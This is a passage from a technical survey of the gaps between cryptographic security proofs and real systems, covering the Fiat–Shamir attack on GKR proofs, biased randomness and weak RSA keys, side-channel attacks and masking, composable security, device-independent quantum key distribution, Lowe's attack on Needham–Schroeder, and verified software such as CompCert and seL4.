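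The second main theorem covers useful programs. For any circuit C that the system accepts, any public input and any desired output y*, Khovratovich and colleagues construct another circuit that computes the same function as C. A cheating prover can produce an accepted proof that the new circuit outputs y* on that input, whether or not it does.

The construction adds a switch to the end of C. The switch takes four numbers a, b, c and d and calculates (a − b)(c − d) + d. The new circuit gives the switch γ, γ − 1, the correct output y and the desired output y*. Since a − b is 1, the switch always returns y. If y is 7 and y* is 1,000, for example, it calculates 1 × (7 − 1,000) + 1,000 = 7. The cheat pretends that the first two numbers were both 0, which would make the switch return 1,000. The real and pretended pairs are the same as in the simpler attack. This time the circuit gets γ by simulating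 the protocol's questions about the switch, so that the verifier checks a point where the two pairs agree.

Testing cannot reveal the flaw, because the altered circuit gives the right answer on every input. Any security guarantee would have to depend on how the program is written as well as on what it computes.

### How serious the attack is

The company Polyhedra offers a version of this proof system called Expander. Polyhedra Network's *Introducing Expander* describes it as the fastest open-source proof system then available, already tested on the company's system for passing data between blockchains. Khovratovich and colleagues told Polyhedra about the attack shortly before publishing it in January 2025, and the company quickly issued a patch based on their suggested change.

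The suggested defence is to ensure that the circuits cannot calculate the hash function. A designer can use a deeper hash function, or limit the circuits' depth by having the prover commit to intermediate results. Khovratovich and colleagues know of no attack on systems with these restrictions, but leave open whether such systems are secure.

Banning circuits that contain the hash function's code does not prevent the attack, because some circuits can run any program the prover supplies as input, including the malicious code. The version of this attack that works with every hash function and commitment needs a very deep circuit and is impractical, but a more efficient version works with several common kinds of commitment. Many blockchain systems also use recursive proofs, which prove that a computer has checked another proof. Their circuits have a legitimate need to compute the hash function.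 A proof in the random oracle model cannot cover this use, because a random oracle has no code to put in a circuit.

Experts disagree about the danger. Justin Thaler of Georgetown University told Quanta Magazine that ordinary bugs in Fiat–Shamir software were a more urgent worry, since users would probably choose more efficient programs than the malicious ones. Canetti pointed out that programmers often adapt code for different machines and that complex code is hard to audit, so an attacker might slip in the malicious part unnoticed. Eylon Yogev of Bar-Ilan University thought criminals could easily use the attack to steal money. The risk is greatest where strangers can submit programs. If a blockchain accepts proofs for only one program, written by people with no wish to cheat, the attacker must first get that program changed.

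In *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (2025), Gal Arnon and Yogev proposed a defence that does not limit what the circuits can compute. The prover must solve a puzzle before calculating each question and include the solution in the hash. Checking a solution is quick, but finding one takes more work than the whole circuit performs, so the circuit cannot calculate the question itself. The prover cannot supply the solution as a secret input either, because the puzzle depends on the commitment to that input.

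Arnon and Yogev proved their transform secure in a more realistic model, in which circuits may also query the random oracle. The ordinary Fiat–Shamir transform is insecure in that model, so the model captures the known attack. But the theorem covers only three-message protocols, while GKR has many rounds. The model also still treats the hash function as an oracle, so it might miss attacks that exploit the structure of a real hash function.

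### Programs that write the statement

The GKR attack exploits the fact that the protocol, unusually, makes the prover commit only to the input. Many other systems require a commitment to a record of the entire calculation. Committing only to the input saves work, but it also lets a malicious circuit calculate the hash without leaving a committed record.

*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extended the attack to some protocols outside the GKR family. In many recent systems, software converts a user's program into a long list of equations, and the proof shows that these equations have a solution. If the verifier's first question depends on a fingerprint of the program rather than the equations, a malicious program may be able to calculate the question and then generate equations to suit it. Fenzi showed that this breaks variants of two well-known systems, Spartan and Aurora,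 if the attacker controls the program and the conversion is flexible enough.

The remedy is to calculate the first question from the finished equations. Fenzi proved that the system with generated equations is then as secure as the underlying system is when the equations are supplied directly, apart from any loss in the reduction. This theorem closes the gap created by the conversion, but it does not show that the underlying system is secure with a real hash function.

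### Hash functions that can replace the oracle

The 1998 impossibility theorem concerns hash functions that must resist every evasive relation, including relations that involve the hash function itself. Many protocols need much less. Suppose that when the statement is false, a cheating prover who sends a first message a can answer only one question, f(a). The Fiat–Shamir transform is then safe if nobody can find an a whose hash equals f(a).

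Some interactive proofs have this form. In one classic protocol, the prover locks up some information and the verifier asks one of two questions about it. If the statement is false, the prover can answer at most one of the two. Repeating the protocol 100 times in parallel gives 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists of questions, and a cheating prover can answer every question on at most one list. Anyone who holds a key to the locked information can calculate which list it is.

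A construction from 2018 achieves the required property with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. The public description of the hash function contains an encrypted program. To hash an input, a computer runs the encrypted program on it, and the resulting ciphertext is the hash.

In normal use, the encrypted program is a dummy. The security proof replaces it with a program that calculates f(a), decrypts the result, and adds 1. The hash of a is then an encryption of a number 1 larger than the decryption of f(a). If the hash equalled f(a), its decryption would be 1 larger than itself, which is impossible. An attacker cannot tell which program the ciphertext contains, so finding an a whose hash equals f(a) must also be infeasible when the program is a dummy.

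This argument needs an extra assumption because the encrypted program contains the encryption's own secret key. *Noninteractive Zero Knowledge for NP from (Plain) Learning With Errors* (Peikert and Shiehian, 2019) removed that assumption. Its hash function relies only on the hardness of learning with errors, the problem of solving noisy equations that underlies lattice encryption, and therefore on the hardness of worst-case lattice problems. The hash function gives single-message zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing except that the statement is true, for every statement with an efficiently checkable solution.

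The result is compatible with the 1998 theorem because the designer first limits the size of f, then chooses a hash function that no f within that limit is large enough to compute. The patches for GKR are also meant to make the hash function too complex for the circuit to compute, but they come without a proof.

Cryptographers have removed the random oracle from this class of proofs and kept the guarantee, but someone has to set up the hash function's public description in advance, and the hash itself takes far more computation than SHA-256. Arnon and Yogev note that such methods often lack concrete efficiency and have limited practical use.

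Even the GKR protocol has a secure version. In *Fiat-Shamir*, Canetti, Chen and colleagues (2019) constructed explicit hash functions that give short single-message proofs for a class of fast parallel calculations. Their result applies when the verifier knows the whole input and the calculation has a regular structure. The system that Khovratovich and colleagues attacked adds a secret input with a short commitment, which makes it much more useful, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

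### Short commitments and Micali's construction

Micali's construction shows the general reason short commitments cause trouble. The prover writes a long proof in a format that a verifier can check by reading a few random positions. The prover then commits to the proof with a short fingerprint, hashes the fingerprint to choose the positions, and reveals only those positions.

The fingerprint is much shorter than the proof, so a vast number of proofs share each fingerprint. Finding two of them is infeasible, but they exist, and for almost any choice of positions one of them may pass. The hash function therefore no longer has just a small set of bad choices of positions to avoid. James Bartusek and colleagues showed in 2019 that with one specially designed commitment, Micali's construction is insecure no matter which hash function chooses the positions.

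Guan and Yogev (2025), in *Micali's SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir*, made the set of bad questions small again. They use a long proof with a short digest, called a shadow, that is enough to predict the verifier's decision on every question. Their commitment is too short to fix the whole proof, but it fixes the shadow, and the prover cannot tell which function of the proof it fixes. A false statement then has only a few bad questions for each shadow, and a hash function based on learning with errors can avoid them.

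The construction needs no random oracle but still relies on strong assumptions. Learning with errors is enough for the hash function, but the commitment requires assumptions beyond that. An earlier version of the paper, *SNARGs for NP via Fiat–Shamir in the Plain Model*, built the commitment with indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program computes. Known methods of obfuscation are extremely slow. Proofs in that version also grow roughly as the square root of the statement's size, making them far longer than proofs in the random oracle model.

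The guarantee is also weaker than blockchain designers want. It is non-adaptive, meaning it covers only false statements chosen before the system's public description exists, whereas the basic GKR attacker chooses the circuit afterwards. Other researchers had already built short proofs from obfuscation by a different route, so the main advance is showing that no attack can break Micali's method for every choice of components. Basing the commitment on a weaker assumption will improve the whole construction.

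### Encryption, signatures and proof systems in use

Public-key encryption does not need a random oracle, since the proof of the Cramer–Shoup scheme uses an ordinary property of hash functions instead. Rosario Gennaro, Shai Halevi and Tal Rabin also removed the random oracle from RSA signatures in 1999, although they had to assume that a stronger version of the RSA problem is hard. Both schemes keep the security guarantee with moderate drawbacks.

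Neither became the usual choice. The standard proofs for ML-KEM, the lattice encryption standard, model its hash functions as random oracles. Ed25519, a common signature scheme, and ML-DSA, the lattice signature standard of 2024, both use the Fiat–Shamir transform. Nobody has found an attack of the 1998 or GKR kind on these schemes. There is also reason to expect them to be safer than general-purpose proof systems, because a signer proves knowledge of one particular secret, so the attacker has no program in which to hide a copy of the hash function. But this argument is based on the form of the known attacks. Without a proof that avoids random oracles, the evidence for security is still largely experience, as it was for Bellare and Rogaway.

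There is less of that experience with general-purpose proof systems, and more reason to doubt them. Worldcoin's *Fiat-Shamir*, part of the documentation for the GKR prover Remainder, bases security on the random oracle model and assumes that Poseidon's core operation behaves like an ideal random permutation. After the 2025 attack, no assumption about Poseidon alone can justify this approach for circuits deep enough to compute Poseidon, so security also depends on which circuits the system accepts and who writes them.

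*Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) proves the soundness of a GKR system that updates large databases, and a computer has checked the central part of the proof. The theorem assumes that a verifier draws each question uniformly and independently. The running system instead gets its questions from a hash function, and the paper explicitly makes no security claim about that version.

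## Imperfect randomness, leaking devices and protocols run together, 1996 to 2026

Proofs in cryptography usually also assume that the computers running a scheme have perfectly random bits, that an attacker sees only the messages they send, and that no other protocol interferes. Real machines don't meet any of these assumptions exactly.

### Slightly biased random bits

Physical sources of random bits, such as electrical noise, are never perfectly balanced. If the bits are independent and all have the same bias, a method that John von Neumann described in 1951 removes it. The computer takes the bits in pairs, outputs 0 for 01 and 1 for 10, and skips 00 and 11. Since 01 and 10 are equally likely, the output is perfectly random.

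In the 1980s Miklos Santha and Umesh Vazirani studied a less regular source. Each bit is 1 with a probability between, say, 49 and 51 percent, but the exact probability can depend on the other bits in an unknown way. They proved that no deterministic program can turn a single such source into even one bit that is guaranteed to be less biased.

In 2004 Dodis, Ong and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Cryptography with Imperfect Randomness* that encryption, commitment and secret sharing are impossible if they have to work with every source of slightly biased bits. For example, suppose a scheme encrypts one bit using a random string r. The first bit of the ciphertext is 1 for half of all strings r if the message is 0, and for the other half if the message is 1. Now take a source that makes each string in the first half more likely than each string in the second, in the ratio 51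 to 49. Each bit of r is still 1 with a probability between 49 and 51 percent, whatever the other bits are, so the bits are only slightly biased. But the first ciphertext bit is now 1 in 51 percent of encryptions of 0 and 49 percent of encryptions of 1, which leaks a little information about the message.

By the general theorem, two functions of the random string must agree on almost every string if no feasible test can distinguish their outputs under any slightly biased source. Encryptions of 0 and 1 would then be the same ciphertexts, so nobody could decrypt them. A sender could open a commitment to either value, and the holders of a shared secret could not recover it. No hardness assumption avoids this result, which holds even if the bias shrinks as any fixed inverse power of the key length.

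Signatures can remain secure with this source because a forger's chance of success is very small to begin with. No string of 256 bits has a probability above 0.51²⁵⁶, which is about 159 times its probability under perfect randomness. If a forger succeeds on a fraction 2⁻¹²⁸ of all strings, the bias raises the chance of success to at most about 2⁻¹²¹. The same argument doesn't work for encryption, where an attacker can already guess the encrypted bit correctly half the time. For sources with much less entropy (unpredictability), Dodis and colleagues built signatures from the stronger assumption that some function stays hard to invert even when its input comes from such a source.

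Authentication therefore keeps its guarantee, with some drawbacks, but secrecy does not. Two independent sources would restore secrecy, because a program can combine them into nearly perfect bits, but Dodis and colleagues doubt that sources inside one machine are independent. The impossibility result concerns the worst possible source. There is no reason to expect ordinary electrical noise to be biased against a particular scheme, but a saboteur could introduce such a bias. *On the (Im)Possibility of Tamper-Resilient Cryptography* considers an attacker who can tamper with each random bit with probability p as the device produces it, and proves that this attacker can break any encryption or commitment scheme with probability p.

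### Weak keys on the internet

Researchers found much cruder failures in the field than a 1 percent bias. In *Mining Your Ps and Qs*, Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues (2012) collected public keys from across the internet after a scan found 29 million hosts for HTTPS, which protects web pages, and 23 million for SSH, a protocol for remote login.

An RSA key is the product of two secret primes. If two devices' keys share one prime, anyone can find it with Euclid's algorithm for common divisors, just as one can find the common factor 7 of 77 and 91. Researchers used this method to obtain the private keys of 0.5 percent of HTTPS hosts. They also found that 0.75 percent of TLS certificates shared keys because of insufficient entropy, and suspected that another 1.70 percent came from the same faulty software.

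Nearly all the vulnerable machines were routers, firewalls and similar devices, from 54 manufacturers according to the project's page, *Widespread Weak Keys in Network Devices*. Many generated their keys when first switched on, before they had collected any unpredictable data. Large websites were not affected. Princeton CITP's *New research* notes that a trusted authority had signed only one of the factorable web keys, and that key's certificate had expired.

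Heninger and colleagues also obtained the private keys of 1.03 percent of SSH hosts from their DSA signatures. DSA needs a new secret random number for each signature. If two signatures use the same number, anyone can find the private key by solving two equations. The positive theorem therefore applies to signature schemes designed for poor randomness, not to DSA.

Newer schemes such as Ed25519 calculate this number by hashing secret key material with the message, so signing needs no random bits. The calculation must also be exactly right. PuTTY, a popular remote-login program, used a 512-bit hash for a signature type that needs 521-bit numbers, so the top nine bits were always zero. Fabian Bäumer and Marcus Brinkmann found in 2024 that about 60 signatures were enough to reveal the private key.

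Linux developers closed the gap at startup in 2012, but Hastings, Fried and Heninger still found many faulty devices online (*Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices*, 2016). Bitsight's *The Impact of Flawed Pseudorandom Number Generators in Network Devices* reports that, in random samples of 10 million RSA keys, the number that shared a prime fell from over 20,000 in 2015 to just over 1,200 in 2021. Manufacturers achieved this by improving the randomness, so the proofs did not have to change.

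### Timing and power attacks

Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that the time a computer takes can reveal its private key. Simple RSA software decrypts by working through the secret exponent bit by bit, squaring a number at every bit and doing an extra multiplication when the bit is 1. The attacker times many decryptions, guesses the next bit, calculates how long that step should take for each ciphertext, and checks whether the predictions fit the measured times. In 2003 David Brumley and Dan Boneh extracted a web server's private key over a local network by timing its responses.

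In 1999 Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun did the same with power consumption, which varies slightly with the data a chip is handling. For an AES key, the attacker guesses one byte and uses it to predict one bit of an intermediate result for each of thousands of known messages. The attacker sorts the power recordings into two groups by the predicted bit and compares their averages. The averages differ clearly at the moment the chip handles that bit only if the guess is correct. Each of the 16 bytes takes at most 256 guesses, or 4,096 in total, compared with 2¹²⁸ for the whole key at once.

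The security proofs were still valid, but they covered an attacker who sees only inputs and outputs. Programmers responded to timing attacks with constant-time code, in which neither the sequence of instructions nor the memory addresses depend on secrets. This assumes that such code takes the same time whatever the data. Spectre, which exploits the way processors run instructions ahead of time, and Hertzbleed, published in 2022, both use processor behavior that the simple model behind such code leaves out. Hertzbleed works because many processors slow down when they use too much power, so differences in power become differences in time. The Hertzbleed team recovered keys from two constant-time implementations of SIKE in 36 and 89 hours.

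### Leakage in the theorem

Theorists began to include leakage in the definition of security. In 2009 Adi Akavia, Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan proved that Regev's lattice encryption stays secure even if the attacker learns any function of the private key, as long as the output is much shorter than the key. This condition suits attacks that recover part of a memory chip's contents, but it fits power attacks badly because a single recording of power use can be far longer than the key, although most of it is noise.

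Masking exploits that noise. The device splits each secret bit x into d random shares whose sum modulo 2 is x, and computes with the shares. Any d − 1 shares reveal nothing about x. Suppose one measurement lets the attacker guess each share correctly 55 percent of the time. With two shares, the sum of the guesses is right only 50.5 percent of the time, because a single wrong guess flips the sum. In general, if each guess is right with probability (1 + ε)/2, the sum of d guesses is right with probability (1 + εᵈ)/2, and the attacker needs roughly 1/ε²ᵈ measurements to detect this advantage.

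| Shares | Measurements if each guess is 55% reliable | If each guess is 95% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 to 2 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1 to 2 |
| 4 | 100 million | 2 to 3 |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 3 to 4 |

The attacker's work grows exponentially with the number of shares, but the growth is fast enough to matter only when the leakage is noisy. Suresh Chari and colleagues proved such a bound for a single masked bit in 1999.

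Whole calculations are harder to protect because multiplying two masked bits mixes their shares. Yuval Ishai, Amit Sahai and David Wagner showed in 2003 how to multiply safely when an attacker can read the exact values on a limited number of wires. With six shares, each multiplication uses 36 partial products and 15 fresh random bits. Alexandre Duc, Stefan Dziembowski and Sebastian Faust proved in 2014 that security against this attacker implies security against one who sees a sufficiently noisy version of every wire.

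Measured devices often violate the model in two ways. The proofs assume that each share leaks separately, but when a processor overwrites one share with another, its power use depends on both. With two shares, that reveals the secret directly. Josep Balasch and colleagues showed in 2014 that this can halve the number of shares an attacker has to combine. Circuits also produce brief false signals. Newer models include both effects, and designers deal with them by adding registers and random bits.

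The other problem is that small processors can produce too little noise for masking to work. Olivier Bronchain and François-Xavier Standaert attacked masked AES software on two common ARM chips in 2021. On the Cortex-M0, they broke six-share masking with fewer than 10 recordings and a search through 2³² keys. On the noisier Cortex-M3, breaking five shares took 1,000 recordings and a search through 2⁴⁴ keys. These results agree with the theory, which guarantees little security when noise is low. Engineers can hardly judge from the number of shares alone whether masking will work, but they can find out before selling a chip by measuring its noise.

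### Protocols that run together

A protocol can be secure on its own and fail when others run beside it. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, bidders might commit to their bids and open them later. In one well-known scheme, the commitment to a bid x is gˣhʳ modulo a prime, where g and h are public and r is random. This hides x perfectly, but a rival can multiply Alice's commitment by g to get a valid commitment to x + 1. When Alice reveals x and r, the rival reveals x + 1 and r and outbids her. The usual definition of a commitment doesn't rule this out, because it covers only one sender and one receiver.

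Canetti's *Universally Composable Security* (2001) gave a definition that covers all such combinations. It compares a protocol with an ideal service run by a trusted party. For commitments, the service records the bid, tells the receiver only that a bid exists, and reveals it when the bidder asks. A program called the environment represents everything else on the network. It chooses the inputs, reads the outputs and exchanges messages with the attacker throughout.

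The protocol is secure if, for every attacker, there is a simulator that interacts only with the ideal service and produces a result the environment cannot distinguish from the real one. A theorem guarantees that any larger system designed for the ideal service behaves the same way when the protocol replaces that service, no matter how many copies run at once. With the ideal service, a rival bidder has nothing to multiply by g, so a protocol that meets the definition also prevents that attack.

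Canetti and Fischlin proved in *Universally Composable Commitments* (2001) that two parties cannot achieve the definition for commitments without some trusted setup. When the attacker plays the bidder, the simulator must work out the bid from the commitment messages so that it can give the bid to the ideal service. But a dishonest receiver could then run the same program on an honest bidder's messages and learn the bid early. Older proofs avoided this conflict by rewinding the attacker and rerunning it with different messages. Under this definition, the attacker is in constant contact with the environment, which the simulator cannot rewind.

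A shared random string gives the simulator an advantage that no real participant has. Suppose the string contains a public encryption key whose private key nobody knows, and every commitment includes an encryption of the bid. In the proof, the simulator generates the string itself and keeps the private key, so it can read the bid. A second hidden key lets the simulator make commitments that it can later open to any value. According to Canetti's survey *Treading the Impossible*, protocols exist for practically any cryptographic task when participants share such a string, but otherwise they generally require most participants to be honest.

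The guarantee therefore depends on trusting whoever generates the string, who could secretly keep the private key. Blockchain projects, which need similar strings for succinct proofs, reduce this risk by having many people contribute. Ethereum completed one such string in 2023 with more than 140,000 contributions, and it is safe if at least one contributor deleted their secret.

The string is also an idealization. Canetti, Pass and shelat pointed out in *Cryptography from Sunspots* (2007) that all known proofs failed if the string's distribution differed even slightly from the specified one. They showed how to use a string with an unknown distribution if it has enough entropy and meets some other conditions. If unrelated protocols share the same public string, commitment becomes impossible again, and designers need a stronger setup, such as registered keys.

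Canetti, Lin and Pass, in *Adaptive Hardness and Composable Security in the Plain Model from Standard Assumptions* (2010), assumed no setup beyond authenticated communication. They weakened the guarantee by letting the simulator use more computing time than any real attacker has. An attack on the protocol then corresponds to an attack on the ideal service, though that attack may take an infeasible amount of time. The weaker guarantee is enough when the ideal service would be safe even against unlimited computing power.

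### Key distribution with untrusted equipment

Quantum key distribution lets two people create a shared secret key by measuring quantum particles. Its security rests on physics rather than on the difficulty of a mathematical problem. But the usual proofs assume that the light sources and detectors behave exactly as specified, and researchers have broken real systems whose equipment behaved differently.

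Device-independent key distribution uses a game to test the equipment while it runs. Alice and Bob each receive a random bit, x and y, and their devices output bits a and b without communicating. They win if a and b differ when x and y are both 1, and agree otherwise. Devices with outputs fixed in advance can satisfy at most three of the four cases, so they win at most 75 percent of the time. Devices that share entangled particles can win about 85 percent of the time. Any result above 75 percent shows that the outputs were not all fixed in advance, and a theorem converts the winning rate into a limit on what an eavesdropper can know. At 82.65 percent, for example, at least 0.6 bits of each output are secret on average, however the devices work inside.

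Three groups published experiments in 2022. Nadlinger, Drmota and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental quantum key distribution certified by Bell's theorem*, generated a complete key with two trapped ions about 2 metres apart. *Experimental device-independent quantum key distribution between distant users* (2021) used rubidium atoms 400 metres apart, but its key rate assumes an unlimited number of measurements. According to *Device-Independent Quantum Key Distribution with Majorana Memories* (2026), the third experiment used photons, reached 220 metres of fibre and relied on the same assumption.

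*Device-independent quantum key distribution over 100 km with single atoms* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the distance considerably. Over 11 kilometres of fibre, the team collected 1.2 million entangled pairs in 624 hours, enough for an estimated 135,300 secret bits. At that rate, a 128-bit key takes more than half an hour to generate. The 100-kilometre result again assumes unlimited data. Both atoms were in the same laboratory, connected by spools of fibre.

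| Experiment | Untrusted equipment | Distance | Key rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadlinger and colleagues | all quantum devices | 2 m | 3.4 bits per second |
| Lu and colleagues | all quantum devices | 11 km | 0.06 bits per second |
| Partly trusted system, 2026 | measuring station only | 152 km | 23.9 bits per second |

The last row comes from *Experimental Measurement-Device-Independent Quantum Key distribution with Flawed State-Preparation over 300 km* (2026). Its security proof still needs a description of the light sources, including their measured flaws, but makes no assumption about the detectors. This partial trust allows much faster key generation over a much longer distance than dropping all trust in the devices. Photon loss is the main obstacle to dropping all trust. *Certification of quantum correlations at arbitrary distances through routed Bell tests* (Sekatski, Pauwels and colleagues,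 2026) proposes to reduce this problem by sending some particles to an extra test device nearby.

Nadlinger and colleagues list four remaining assumptions: quantum theory is correct, the laboratories leak nothing, Alice and Bob choose their measurements at random and in private, and their ordinary computers are trustworthy. They consider the assumption about leaks the most critical in practice. Before measuring each ion, they moved it away from the lens that leads to the fibre to prevent leaks. The randomness assumption can be weakened, at least in theory. Roger Colbeck and Renato Renner proved in 2012 that quantum devices can turn a Santha–Vazirani source with a small enough bias into nearly perfect random bits, which no ordinary program can do.

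Running the protocol repeatedly on the same devices creates a further problem, because the devices can leak earlier keys. Barrett, Colbeck and Kent (2012), in *Memory Attacks on Device-Independent Quantum Cryptography*, considered devices that a dishonest manufacturer has built to store the first day's key. On the second day, Alice and Bob publish some of the devices' answers to check the winning rate, and the devices can encode bits of the old key in those answers. If this happens rarely enough, it looks like ordinary noise.

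Encrypting the published answers stops this leak, but a device can still make the protocol fail on a day whose number encodes part of the key. This attack is slow, since leaking ten bits can take almost three years. A faster attack is possible if Alice also uses the device with someone who works for the manufacturer and can decrypt the answers. Barrett and colleagues saw no complete defence against this except isolating or destroying used devices, which is costly. *Quantum Complementarity Approach to Device-Independent Security* (2021) still called a complete solution to memory attacks an open question.

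## Formal verification from 1978 to 2013 and the step from model to machine code

A formal proof concerns a model of a protocol or program, and the model can leave out something that a person or a machine is able to do. The protocol that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published in 1978 is a famous example. It lets two people on a network confirm each other's identity, using public-key encryption and nonces, which are random numbers for a single use. If Alice and Bob already have each other's public keys, it takes three messages:

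1. Alice sends Bob a nonce Na and her name, encrypted with Bob's key.
2. Bob returns Na with a nonce of his own, Nb, encrypted with Alice's key.
3. Alice returns Nb, encrypted with Bob's key.

Only Bob can read the first message, so Alice takes the return of Na as proof that she has reached him. Bob draws the same conclusion about Alice when Nb comes back.

In 1989 Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham published the BAN logic, a set of rules for working out what each participant in a protocol is entitled to believe. *Attacking authentication protocols* (1996) gives a typical principle: if you believe only you and B know X, you should believe that any encrypted message you receive containing X originally came from B. Burrows, Abadi and Needham derived that Alice and Bob end up sharing both nonces as secrets, and suggested using the nonces to authenticate later messages.

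Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, showed how Ian, a dishonest user of the same network, can convince Bob that he is Alice:

1. Alice starts an ordinary session with Ian and sends him Na and her name, encrypted with Ian's key.
2. Ian decrypts this, encrypts it again with Bob's key, and sends it to Bob.
3. Bob replies to Alice with Na and Nb, encrypted with her key. Ian intercepts the reply but cannot read it.
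4. Ian forwards it to Alice as his own reply. She accepts it because it contains Na.
5. Alice returns Nb to Ian, encrypted with Ian's key.
6. Ian encrypts Nb with Bob's key and sends it to Bob.

Bob now accepts Ian's messages as Alice's. If Bob is a bank, Ian can order a transfer from Alice's account to his own.

In the attack, Ian passes on a nonce that only he and Alice were supposed to know, without breaking any encryption or stealing a key. The BAN proof does not cover this because Burrows and his coauthors assumed that participants do not reveal shared secrets, and stated that they did not consider untrustworthy participants.

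Lowe's fix adds Bob's name to the second message. Alice expects a reply from Ian, so she stops when she finds Bob's name in it. In 1995 Lowe only conjectured that the new protocol was safe. A year later, *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* applied FDR, a program that searches all possible states of a small model, and found the attack on the old protocol but none on the new one. Lowe then proved that if the small system is secure, a system of any size is too. Dropping the assumption of honest participants therefore required adding only one name to one message.

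### From perfect encryption to real encryption

Lowe's conjecture left out attacks that depend on the encryption method. Proofs of this kind usually assume that nobody can decrypt or change a ciphertext without the key. Real encryption can violate this assumption even when it has a security proof.

Suppose Alice and Bob use Goldwasser and Micali's bit-by-bit scheme, whose security proof covers only eavesdroppers. Anyone can flip an encrypted bit by multiplying its ciphertext by the public number y. Ian knows where Bob's name appears in the reply, and in ASCII "Bob" and "Ian" differ in 8 of 24 bits. He multiplies those eight ciphertexts by y, so Alice receives a reply that appears to name Ian, and Lowe's fix fails. Bogdan Warinschi proved in 2003 that the fixed protocol is secure if the encryption also withstands attackers who can have other ciphertexts decrypted.

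In 2000, Abadi and Phillip Rogaway published the first general theorem connecting the two views. In their model, an eavesdropper sees a blank box in place of any ciphertext they cannot decrypt. Encryptions of 0 and 1 under the same unknown key look alike unless the message also contains the key. Abadi and Rogaway proved that if two messages look alike in this model, no feasible program can distinguish their real encrypted versions noticeably better than by guessing.

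The proof takes the unknown keys one at a time and replaces each ciphertext under that key with an encryption of a fixed text. If each replacement improves an attacker's chance of telling the difference by at most ε, and each of the two messages being compared has ten unknown keys, the total improvement is at most 20ε. This step works only if the key does not appear inside any remaining ciphertext, so the proof fails for a key encrypted under itself. The encryption must also hide the length of a message and whether two ciphertexts use the same key.

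This theorem covers only eavesdroppers. In 2004 Daniele Micciancio and Warinschi extended the approach to active attackers, for protocols that use only the stronger kind of public-key encryption. Guarantees proved for these protocols with perfect encryption also hold with real encryption, but other protocols need separate theorems.

The designers of the web protocol TLS 1.3 had help from proof tools before they finished it. In 2016 Cas Cremers, Marko Horvat, Sam Scott and Thyla van der Merwe analyzed a draft with Tamarin, a tool that treats encryption as perfect. They found that a dishonest server could pass a client's signature on to another server and pose as the client. The repair ties the signature to a particular session.

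In 2017 Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Bruno Blanchet and Nadim Kobeissi used another tool, CryptoVerif, to prove the main parts of the protocol secure without assuming perfect encryption. They combined the parts with a manual argument. CryptoVerif constructs security reductions like those cryptographers write by hand, and the proofs rest on assumptions about hard problems and hash functions.

### Objections to proofs about programs

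Some computer scientists doubted that proofs about programs were worth having. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other people read the proof, simplify it and use the result, and that nobody would do this for a long, tedious proof about one program. They added that real programs have complicated specifications and change constantly, and that a small change can have a large effect.

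Some practitioners liked the paper. Pomerantz, a manager in business computing, thanked the journal in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979) for explaining why not to look for formal proofs. Leslie Lamport replied in another *Letter to the Editor* (1979). He later wrote that the paper had made excellent observations but had compared a reasonable engineering approach that used no verification with a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held.

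In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. A proof can establish with certainty what a program does on an abstract machine defined by axioms, but only observation can show whether a physical machine behaves as those axioms require. Fetzer concluded that no proof can guarantee how a running program will perform.

Several verification researchers answered angrily that they had never claimed such certainty and that every use of mathematics in engineering depends on a model that might be wrong. Fetzer's logical point is correct, and seL4's developers accept it. According to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and people have to validate them by other means. How much this matters in practice depends on how much of the system the assumptions cover. In 1988 they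 usually covered the compiler, the operating system and the processor, and verification researchers have since been replacing these assumptions with proofs.

### CompCert

A compiler can introduce errors into a correct program. Xavier Leroy of the French research institute Inria wrote CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language, and proved most of it correct with the proof assistant Coq. The theorem covers source programs without undefined behavior, meaning operations for which the C standard sets no rules, such as reading outside an array. For these programs, the compiled code does only what the source program allows.

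The compiler works in a series of small translations between intermediate languages. Leroy proved that each one preserves the program's behavior, so the guarantee about the source program extends to the compiled code. By 2009 the project had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. On a set of test programs, the compiled code was about 7 percent slower than code from GCC, the usual free compiler, at GCC's first level of optimization.

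Users must still trust some unproved steps. The proof did not cover the parser, which reads the program text, and testers later found errors there. It also left out the assembler and linker, which turn CompCert's output into a file the processor can run.

### The seL4 proof

An operating system's kernel controls the whole machine, so an error in it can defeat every other protection. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) proved that the C code of a small kernel meets its specification. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and the proof is about 200,000 lines long, or 23 for every line of C. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 were specific to this kernel and the rest went into tools and research that other projects can reuse.

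The team used a method called refinement. They wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel does and a detailed one of how it works, then proved that the detailed specification follows the abstract one and that the C code follows the detailed one. The scheduler, which decides what runs next, illustrates one such step.

In the abstract specification, the scheduler may pick any program that is ready to run, or leave the processor idle. Suppose programs A and B are ready, A has the higher priority, and C is waiting for input. The scheduler may then run A, run B or idle. In the detailed specification, the scheduler searches a list for each priority, starting from the highest. It might find C first, because a waiting program can still be on a list, but it checks that C is not ready, removes it from the list and goes on to A.

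The proof of this step must show that the detailed scheduler always chooses a permitted outcome and that the lists still correspond to the abstract state afterwards. Here the scheduler chooses A, which is permitted, so the step is correct. Without the check, the scheduler could start C, which the abstract specification forbids, and the proof would fail. Once every kernel operation has been proved correct in this way, the two descriptions will correspond however long the kernel runs.

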